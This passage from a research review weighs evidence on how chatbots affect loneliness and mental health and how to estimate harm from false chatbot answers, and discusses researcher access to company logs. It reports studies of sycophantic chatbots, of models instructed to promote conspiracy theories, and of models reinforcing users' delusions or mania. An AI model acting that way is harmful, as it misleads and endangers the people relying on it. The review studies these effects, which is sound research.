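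Unusually, more people dropped out of the control group. After two weeks, 86% of the fourteen-day group were still answering, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If contented people in the control group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the final survey for dropout, which is reassuring, but only about the characteristics they measured.

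Among people who answered the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the control group had fully complied. The extension that blocked AI sites worked only in Chrome. It could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers relied on self-reports for the use of other assistants on phones. If the people who lapsed got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 (0.10 / 0.81).

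A bigger weakness is that participants knew they had lost access to ChatGPT. People who expect a break from AI to bring them closer to their friends may report that it did. Participants also reported more in-person contact with others, but this measure has the same weakness. However, a general wish to please the researchers should also have improved their answers about mood, which did not change significantly.

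### Apps designed to help

The largest benefit in any of these trials came from a product built for mental health. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress. They gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, while the rest waited six months. Over those six months, mental health was 0.29 standard deviations better among women with access than among those waiting. Women with access were also up to 27% less likely to have severe symptoms, and more likely to see a psychotherapist.

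The women knew which group they were in, and some on the waiting list may have reported worse moods out of disappointment. The app contains a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments besides its AI agent, so the trial estimates the effect of the whole app.

In the first week 82% of the women opened the app, but by six months fewer than 10% did, and total use averaged about four hours. The benefit lasted even though use fell. Angelucci and colleagues also randomised whether access lasted three months or six. Six months of access raised use by 39% but brought no additional improvement, probably because the women had already learned the habits that helped them.

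Smaller trials of purpose-built chatbots have had mixed results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session reduced distress, compared with only answering questionnaires. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with 486 American students, loneliness fell slightly faster among those given a well-being app. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new students in which a supportive "AI friend" was no better for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce loneliness. The chatbot improved students' mood just after they used it. The researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful.

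### The results side by side

The table also includes the main observational results and a trial of AI advice from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). "SD" means standard deviations. A positive figure means more of the named outcome, which is good for well-being but bad for loneliness.

| Study | Randomised? | Exposure and comparison | People and duration | Outcome | Estimate |
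|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | 14 days without AI, against 1 day | 625 US ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Yes | Mental health app, against a waiting list | 1,964 distressed Mexican women, 6 months | Mental health | +0.29 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Model that seeks a relationship, against one that avoids it | 2,028 UK adults, 4 weeks | Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
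| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Emotional topics, against political ones | The same people | Emotional health | −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Sycophantic chatbot, against a neutral one | 1,364 US adults in four groups, 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | −0.20 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | One session of personal advice, against a chat about hobbies | 2,302 UK adults, 2–3 weeks | Well-being score | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
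| UBC Psychology | Yes | Supportive chatbot, against a journal | 296 students in three groups, 2 weeks | Loneliness | No benefit found |
| Fang and colleagues | No | More daily time with ChatGPT, against less | 981 US adults, 4 weeks | Loneliness | +0.03 (regression coefficient) |
| Survey by Perlis and colleagues | No | Daily AI use, against none | 20,847 US adults, one survey | PHQ-9 | +1.08 points |
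| Emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues | No | Frequent AI use, against less or none | 3,109 US adults, under 7 months | Change in PHQ-9 | −0.18 points (−0.94 to 0.59) |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Chatbot use 1 SD more intensive | 439 Character.AI users, 12 months | Well-being | −0.08 SD |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | No | More social use of chatbots, against less | Over 2,000 adults in four countries, 12 months | Loneliness | Higher on one question, no significant link on a broader measure |

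### Which conflicts are real?

The results of the deactivation trial and the Mexican trial can both be right, even though people benefited from losing AI in one and from receiving it in the other. In the deactivation trial, 84% of people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and the benefit was reduced loneliness. The women in the Mexican trial were distressed and received a self-help course. A general assistant could replace small conversations with colleagues, while a therapy app relieves anxiety.

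Kirk and colleagues' null result for relationship-seeking models is also compatible with the association Zhang and colleagues found on Character.AI. Everyone in the trial talked to a model for five to ten minutes each weekday, and only the model's manner differed. The Character.AI users had chosen a companion and could talk to it for as long as they liked. The trial makes it unlikely that a warmer manner does much harm to the average adult within a month, but it didn't test the effects of using a companion for a year.

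It is harder to say whether the trials contradict the depression survey. In the deactivation trial, two weeks without AI made no significant difference to people's emotional state, which would be surprising if daily use had been making them depressed and the effect wore off quickly. But if PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 6, the survey's gap of 1.08 points is 0.18 standard deviations, and the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its result is compatible with the emulated trial and with confounding as the explanation for the survey, but doesn't add much support for either.

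The two kinds of study conflict more over heavy use and loneliness. In the deactivation trial, the effect of giving up AI on loneliness was no greater among people who had used it for longer each day (a difference of 0.002, p = 0.97). Heavy users should have benefited most if each additional minute with a chatbot made people lonelier, so the result fits the explanation that lonely people talk to chatbots for longer. The evidence is weak, because participants estimated their own daily use and the trial was too small to exclude a modest difference.

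The trial by Luettgau and colleagues contains the clearest example of a misleading observational result. They randomly assigned people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or hobbies. Two to three weeks later, those who had followed the model's personal advice had improved by 0.11 more than those who hadn't, with an interval that excluded zero. An analyst who had data only on the personal-problem group might well conclude that the advice worked. But people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved just as much, by 0.17, and the two randomised groups ended up with almost the same well-being. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues can't rule out that following any suggestion helps, but they found no evidence that advice on personal problems helps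 more than suggestions about hobbies.

### What short trials of volunteers miss

These trials enrolled about 10,000 people and followed them for roughly 1,500 person-years, two thirds of that time in Mexico. At the ordinary rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 adults a year, we would expect 0.4 cases across all the trials. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, the trials would probably not show it. If none of the 1,000 people in a trial suffer a harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would be 2.7 million people among 900 million users.

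Safeguards make severe harms even less likely to appear in a trial. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply and replace any that seemed harmful. They estimate that without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Using the check was right, but it meant the trial tested a safer product than the one the public was using.

Trials can still help interpret individual cases. Within three weeks, about 6–8% of people in every group of the advice trial crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety, or became clearly worse. Any of them could truthfully have said that they got worse after talking to a chatbot, but this was about as common among people who had chatted about hobbies as in the other groups.

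The trials also leave out the people we should be most concerned about. OpenAI and MIT excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and the Mexican trial took only adults. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company is unlikely to give it up for $40 a week. Nobody has randomised people to years of use. As fewer people remain who have never used AI, trials that introduce it to them will become harder to run and less representative.

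No company appears to have published a trial that randomised ordinary users of its live product and measured their mental health. Phang and colleagues, whose lead authors work at OpenAI, argue that users should know about and consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a good reason not to run such trials in secret, but a company could still invite many of its users to join one.

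### Using a trial to test an observational method

For questions that trials can't answer, researchers will have to rely on observational methods. They can first test a method on a question that a trial has already answered, as the RCT-DUPLICATE project did for drugs. The method has to estimate the same effect as the trial, in similar people, with the same outcome and follow-up. Otherwise the two results could differ because they estimate different effects, or agree by luck.

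In the OpenAI and MIT studies, a simple observational comparison of voice and text disagreed with a randomised experiment. In about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers for emotional cues fired three to ten times as often in voice as in text. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear increase with voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Part of the difference between the two results may have another cause, since many people in the trial had set topics and spent little more than the required five minutes. Even so, a method meant to remove confounding should bring the voice-to-text ratio in the ordinary conversations much closer to 1.

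The deactivation trial could serve as a test for studies of loneliness. Researchers would recruit ChatGPT users who meet its entry requirements and give them its loneliness questionnaire every week. Some would stop using AI for two weeks of their own accord, and the researchers would compare them with similar people who carried on. They should settle the adjustments before looking at the outcomes, because they already know the answer they are supposed to get. The difference between the two estimates can then be tested with

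z = (observational estimate − trial estimate) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the observational study and the trial. Suppose the observational study finds that stopping reduces loneliness by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.05. The trial's standard error is about 0.045, so z is −0.20 / 0.067, or −3.0. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps many of the people who stopped were on holiday with their families.

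If the observational estimate were −0.15 instead, z would be −0.7 and the method would pass. But the interval for its bias would run from −0.18 to 0.08, and a bias of −0.18 is larger than the effect the trial found. The trial's precision limits how precisely a method can be tested, so passing is only weak evidence that its bias is small until researchers have larger trials, or several of them.

The Mexican trial shows how comparing heavy users of an app with light ones, a common shortcut, can mislead. The women whose mental health improved most were not the heaviest users, so an analyst who had data only on women with access, and who treated heavier use as a larger dose, could have concluded that the app did little. That would have been roughly right about additional use, since longer access didn't help, but it would have missed the benefit of having the app at all.

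A method that passes a test on loneliness could still fail on other questions. Family history of psychosis, for example, hardly affects how lonely someone feels over two weeks, but it could badly bias a study of psychosis. A test is most useful when people choose their exposure for the same reasons as in the later study. Before studying hospital admissions among companion users, researchers could run a trial in which willing users give up their companion for a month, then check whether their observational method reproduces the effects on sleep and mood found in the trial. If it doesn't, it would be a poor choice for studying admissions.

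## Can harm from false information be estimated in the same way?

Randomised experiments can check observational methods, and they can also help estimate the harm from false information. Researchers can measure experimentally how one false claim affects the people who see it, then use logs to count how many people saw such claims.

Researchers need an experiment to estimate harm from false information because a log records that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine, but seldom whether the user believed it, acted on it or repeated it to a friend. Health records don't help much either, since doctors don't diagnose false beliefs. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 real conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, of which 9 included at least one error. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked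 whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Counting false answers would include the expert, who wasn't fooled, but miss the user who rejected correct answers about vaccines.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used the two-part method in a study published in *Science* in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about COVID vaccines and measured the effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. From these results they predicted the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021. They then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link:

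impact = sum over links of (views × effect of one view)

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users. In the experiment, false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to the health news service CIDRAP. Multiplying views per user by this effect gives roughly 8.7 / 233 × 1.5 = 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did less damage per view, but they lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much, because people viewed them hundreds of millions of times.

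One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had 54.9 million views. Even if each view had only a sixth of the effect, the story would have done more damage than all the flagged links together. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, notes that a headline's effect on intentions to get vaccinated depended on how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, and that being false was not enough to lower those intentions.

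The totals are less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of story. They are based on people's stated intentions, and some of those people would have been vaccinated anyway. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users is 5.3 million people, but the researchers' exploratory estimate of lost vaccinations was at most 3 million. Multiplication also assumes that the tenth story someone sees has as much effect as the first, but the average user had about twelve views of vaccine links. The 46-fold ratio is less sensitive to both problems because they affect flagged and unflagged stories in broadly similar ways.

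### The same calculation for a chatbot

Suppose 100 million people each ask a chatbot one question about a medicine in a month. It gives a false answer to 5% of them, and 30% of those people believe it. Of the believers, 1% do something they would not have done after a correct answer, such as stopping a drug. The result is

100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 15,000 people

None of these inputs is known exactly. The table gives an invented but reasonable range for each one and shows how much it contributes to the uncertainty in the total. The calculation assumes the inputs are independent and uses the logarithm of each range, because uncertainties in multiplied quantities add on a log scale.

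| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 90–110 million | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| Answered falsely | 2.5–10% | 4 | 8% |
| Believed | 15–60% | 4 | 8% |
| Changed behaviour | 0.1–10% | 100 | 85% |

If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the total could be from about 1,200 to 180,000 people. Knowing the exact share of false answers would narrow this only to between 1,400 and 170,000. Knowing the change in behaviour to within a factor of four would instead narrow it to between 4,500 and 50,000. Companies publish far more about how often their models are wrong than about what people do with wrong answers, so most of the effort is going into an input that contributes less to the uncertainty.

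### How often are chatbots wrong in real use?

Even the share of false answers varies widely with the model. An OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies contained at least one major false claim, compared with 11.6% for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for the version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the error rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search below 1% in five subject areas, which included tax, law and news but not medicine. A language model with web access graded the replies, so these rates contain classifier error too.

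OpenAI reports a different kind of test for GPT-6 Astra, using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. The results can help a company choose between two models but can't be used in the multiplication.

Error rates also vary by topic and product. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found errors in 60% of real exchanges about mathematics and about dates, the highest rates of any topic. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimated that 21.9% of answers from a Korean financial service's chatbot were hallucinations. That count includes wrongful refusals to answer, which may be a nuisance but don't give anyone a false belief.

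Press reports sometimes estimate the number of false answers without estimating the harm they cause. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi tested the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. The Decoder reports that they were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded the model. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) combines the error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is right (5 trillion a year is 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million), but the estimate assumes that every search produces an AI answer and that answers to ordinary searches are wrong as often as answers to Oumi's benchmark questions. Even a correct count would not measure how many people were misled.

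### What one conversation can do to a belief

The best evidence on belief comes from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot what to argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a model randomly assigned to promote or refute it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

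| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model refuted the theory, compared with 7% when the model promoted it.

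These effects are large and run in both directions. If a chatbot corrects false beliefs in more people than it misleads, the net effect is a benefit. The experiments can't show which happens more often, because the researchers chose the instructions. A count from real logs would have to include corrections as well as errors.

The 13.6 points also can't be used as an estimate of the effect of an ordinary mistake. A wrong answer about a drug interaction isn't written to persuade, and the error may appear only once in a long answer. But someone who asks about a drug interaction probably has no opinion yet and wants to be told. An experiment could measure the effect by taking a random sample of false answers from the logs, much as Allen and colleagues started from real headlines, and showing people either the false answer or a corrected version.

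The sample should also include answers that are accurate but misleading. Costello and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories mostly with false claims, while GPT-4o used mostly accurate ones. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations promoting conspiracy theories where its claims were most accurate. A company that counts only false statements could therefore miss this kind of harm, just as a platform can when it looks only at flagged links.

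Much less is known about behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on what people did, but notes that in other fields, effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always correspond. This is a good reason to measure actions directly instead of assuming that a fixed share of people who believe a false claim will act on it. Political actions are also a poor guide to whether someone will stop taking a medicine.

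People in these experiments also agree to have the conversation. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) argues that few voters would choose to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot for five or ten minutes. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 1% of voters will have one, the average effect is 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves people by 1 point and reaches half of voters has an average effect of 0.5 points, five times as large. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general.

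### Would another source have been worse?

The 15,000 people in the medicines example changed their behaviour compared with what they would have done after a correct answer. But without the chatbot, many would have searched the web or asked a relative, and some of those sources would have been wrong too. The net number is

questions × share who act × (false × believed, chatbot − false × believed, alternative)

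If the alternative is wrong 4% of the time and people believe it as readily as they believe the chatbot, the chatbot adds 3,000 harmful decisions a month (100 million × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.01). If the alternative is wrong 8% of the time, the chatbot prevents 9,000. But if people believe only 15% of what that worse alternative tells them, the chatbot again adds 3,000. Whether the chatbot causes net harm therefore depends on how often the alternative is wrong and how readily people believe it, while the uncertain share of people who act affects only the size of the estimate.

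Tappin reviews experiments that compare chatbots with other sources of information. In two of them, people learned about American crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT, from their own internet searches or not at all. Both sources made people's beliefs more accurate than no information did, with no detectable difference between the two. A later British study with newer chatbots found the same pattern. Chatbots sometimes did as well as or better than material written by scientific bodies, and sometimes worse. Most of this research used older models, so it probably understates how accurate chatbots now are. It does not support the idea that chatbots mislead people more than web searches do, at least on well-documented subjects.

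Whether an AI system is legal can also depend on the comparison. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and thereby cause significant harm. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines specifying whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI or some other source of information.

### Leading questions

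Multiplying averages gives the right estimate only if people who get more false information are as easy to mislead as everyone else. This is doubtful for headlines and even more doubtful for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer depends partly on the user's question.

Suppose 10% of the people in the example ask leading questions, such as why doctors hide the dangers of a drug, and get a false answer 32% of the time. The others get a false answer 2% of the time, so the average is still 5%. Most people who ask leading questions already believe the claim, so a false answer newly convinces only 5% of them, compared with 30% of the others. If an experiment showed false answers to a random sample of users, 27.5% would be newly convinced.

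| | People | False answers | Newly convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 10 million | 3.2 million | 160,000 |
| Other questions | 90 million | 1.8 million | 540,000 |
| Correct total | 100 million | 5 million | 700,000 |
| Product of the averages | 100 million | 5 million | 1,375,000 |

In this example, the simple method gives nearly twice the true number, but it could also underestimate it. If people who ask leading questions are wavering, and a false answer convinces 60% of them, the true number is 2.46 million and the simple method gives 1.65 million. Researchers can avoid the error by measuring exposure and effect separately for each type of user, multiplying the two, and then adding the results.

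Existing experiments don't yet allow harm from false information to be estimated in the same way. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about a theory, which leaves out firm believers and firm sceptics. They found that beliefs shifted less in either direction among frequent AI users, and more among people with greater trust in AI. Frequent users account for a large share of the exposures in any log, so an average over participants may overstate the effect of a typical exposure.

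### Fading and spreading

Effects measured straight after a conversation also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If opinions kept fading at that rate, about 15% would remain after two months. Fading matters a lot if the harm depends on a vote months later, but hardly at all if someone decides the same evening to stop taking a drug. Corrections can reduce the effect sooner. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. But that correction came immediately, and most people who get a false answer from a chatbot never receive one.

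False claims can also reach people who never used the chatbot, which is a form of interference. If each misled person convinces 0.2 others on average, who do the same in turn, the total number of people misled rises by a quarter (1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25). An experiment on individuals would miss that increase.

Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write mock social media posts before and after the conversation, to test their willingness to spread a claim. After a model refuted the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and no increase was statistically significant. Corrections may therefore spread further than falsehoods. The experiment is weaker evidence about medical advice, because people are more likely to pass that on to a relative in private, where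 being wrong has milder consequences for them.

### From a logged answer to a later belief

Neither the Facebook study nor these experiments measured what ordinary users believed after reading an answer recorded in a chatbot's logs. Anthropic's disempowerment study looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, but only within the same conversation.

A company could do better by using the randomness in its model's replies. It could pick out cases where one of the two replies, the one the user saw or the stored spare, was false and the other was correct. A week after the reply, it could ask the users who saw false answers and those who saw correct ones what they believed and what they had done. It should correct the false answers at the end of the questionnaire, and dangerous ones as soon as it finds them.

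Belief would be easy to measure this way, but behaviour would be much harder. If 30% of people who saw the false answer believed the claim, compared with 5% of people who saw the correct one, the company would need about 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of people stop taking their medicine in any given week, and false answers raise that to 2.3%, the company would need about 37,000 people in each group for the same chance.

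The method would also miss errors that a model makes every time, because none of the spare answers would be correct. Some of these errors also appear in the model's sources. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that chatbot replies included doubtful statistics that even the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had repeated. Such errors may reach the most people, but a user who had looked the answer up elsewhere might well have found the same error.

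## Who can get the data, and whose findings can be trusted?

Only the company behind a chatbot can ask its users what they believed and did a week after a particular reply, because nobody else has both the logs and a way to contact those users. The company also has a stake in the answer, since evidence of harm could drive away customers and help people who sue it. Doctors and university researchers have less to lose, but they usually have diagnoses or questionnaires without the logs.

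Companies restrict access to their data to protect users' privacy and to keep useful information from competitors, according to *Grounding AI Policy*, a 2024 report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. The privacy concern is serious because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold data on harm, since a rival would learn little from a rate of hospital admissions about how to build a better product.

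Critics object that the public sees only what companies choose to release. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, argues that researchers need inside contacts even to ask for data, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they depend on a company's goodwill. The Center may also have an interest of its own, since it advised the legal team of Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son.

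### What companies share voluntarily

Outsiders can get evidence in several ways, but hardly any of them provide both exposure and outcome for the same person.

| Route | What outsiders receive | Causal question it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Company study with outside partners | Totals for groups of conversations | Whether conversations changed when a new version arrived |
| Tests on simulated users | Complete simulated conversations | How versions differ in their replies to the same user |
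| Donated chats | Volunteers' conversations and survey answers | Whether mood or use changed first, among volunteers |
| Company grants | Money | Any question that researchers can answer with data they collect themselves |
| US compulsory order | Sworn answers and internal documents, for the regulator | Whether an update changed how long each age group spent chatting |
| California's annual reports | A yearly count and a description of safeguards | None |
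| EU researcher access | Data requested for a particular project | Possibly the effect of a version or safeguard, if the law covers chats |

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals and descriptions of the resulting groups of conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish, even if the results embarrassed the company.

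Those are good terms, but Anthropic kept a lot of control. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and had the final say over what data to share. It redacted or removed groups of conversations that made up 3–4% of each sample, mostly to avoid revealing how users got around safeguards. It also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected faulty wording had made them misleading. Anthropic published the data its partners received, so others can check the partners' analysis, but nobody outside the company can check Claude's answers against the conversations.

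The Oxford group found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but either could have caused the other. METR sampled the weeks before and after a model release to compare how much time the old and new versions saved programmers. Researchers could compare signs of distress in the same way, with the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic gave researchers only totals, however, so they couldn't follow individual users.

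Anthropic also warns against inferring harm from questions that require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will always find one. The partners could test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Studies with outside partners can still leave gaps in coverage. The Harvard economist David Deming helped write a large study of ChatGPT use, but it excluded minors (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

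OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. In August 2026, Transluce used it to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

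Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so the results are good evidence that the models themselves differ. They don't measure how many people became ill, and the percentages aren't rates in ordinary use, since Transluce designed many of the users as difficult cases. It also had to test the older models through the developer interface, without the safeguards of the apps that most people used. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies and a statement of how the arrangement might affect its independence, which other partnerships could easily copy.

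Researchers can bypass the companies altogether by using chats that people donate. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, takes a similar approach by pooling real conversations. But volunteers are not a representative sample of users, and few of them are likely to be children.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) also promises up to $5 million for independent studies of 13- to 17-year-olds, with at most $1 million for each. An internal panel and advisers choose the projects. They consider whether a project could produce trustworthy findings that might be unfavourable to AI companies, but also how well it complements OpenAI's own research agenda. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. SmarterArticles points out that the call neither guarantees a right to publish nor requires researchers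 to register their plans in advance.

The call doesn't mention access to ChatGPT's logs, so grantees may have to collect their own records of use. To detect a rise in depressive episodes from 10% to 12%, a study would need about 7,600 teenagers still taking part after a year. The largest grant would provide about $130 for each of them, which has to cover recruitment, parental consent and a year of follow-up. Competition for such grants is also strong. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for an earlier $2 million programme, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

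### What the law can compel

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It used a power that lets it study industries without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to file a sworn report. For each month, they had to state how many minutes a day people in each age group spent chatting, including the figure for the heaviest 5% of users. They also had to give the dates of each model.

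The FTC's most useful demand may be for every assessment of negative effects and the results of any tests of safeguards, including safeguards the company rejected. Some of those tests may have been randomised experiments that nobody outside the company has seen. But the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so other researchers may never be able to check it. Companies that never measured their users' mental health will also have no such results to provide.

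California's law on companion chatbots will produce much less. Under the California Legislature's *SB 243*, companies must report every year from 1 July 2027 to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), each report must include the number of times the company referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A rise in referrals from 10,000 to 15,000 could mean that the company gained users, that its users are in more distress, or that its software got better at detecting distress.

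According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits and counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up suicide. Those figures couldn't have shown causation either, but comparing detections with referrals would have shown how often the safeguard worked once the company had noticed a problem. The final law lets people sue over injuries that result from violations, and lawsuits can make logs public. The Center for Humane Technology notes that court filings in the Raine case quote Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. Such records can help clarify one death, but they have no comparison group.

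The EU offers the most promising legal route to the data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act will let vetted researchers request data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to minors and to mental well-being. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to the service's publicly available data, which won't help much with studying private conversations.

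It is unclear whether Article 40(4) covers those conversations. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and chats often involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Until this is settled, a researcher who wants to study false answers in ChatGPT's search results has a stronger case than one who wants to study its use for companionship. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI answers take readers away from news sites. The August decision doesn't cover companion apps such as Replika.

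### What a provider would have to record

Access to data helps little if the provider hasn't kept the right records. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a format for recording each run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields, which a chatbot company could adapt.

| MedLog field | What a chatbot company could store | What it makes possible |
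|---|---|---|
| Header | Exact time, and links between turns | Establishing what came first |
| Model | Version, hidden instructions and randomness setting for each reply | Comparing versions and resampling replies |
| User | A stable code, and any group to which chance assigned the user | Following people and analysing experiments |
| Target | Whom the reply concerns, if not the user | Studying harm to other people |
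| Inputs | The message, and anything drawn from memory | Recreating the conditions of a reply |
| Internal artifacts | Unshown replies, with their probabilities | Comparing replies that differed by chance |
| Outputs | The reply as shown, with any warning | Studying safeguards |
| Outcomes | Questionnaires and health records, with consent | Measuring harm |
| Feedback | Ratings and complaints | Noticing new problems |

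The company would also need a dated list of every change to its product, including changes to safeguards, age limits and prices. Without it, an analyst could easily attribute the effect of a new memory feature to a new model released the same week.

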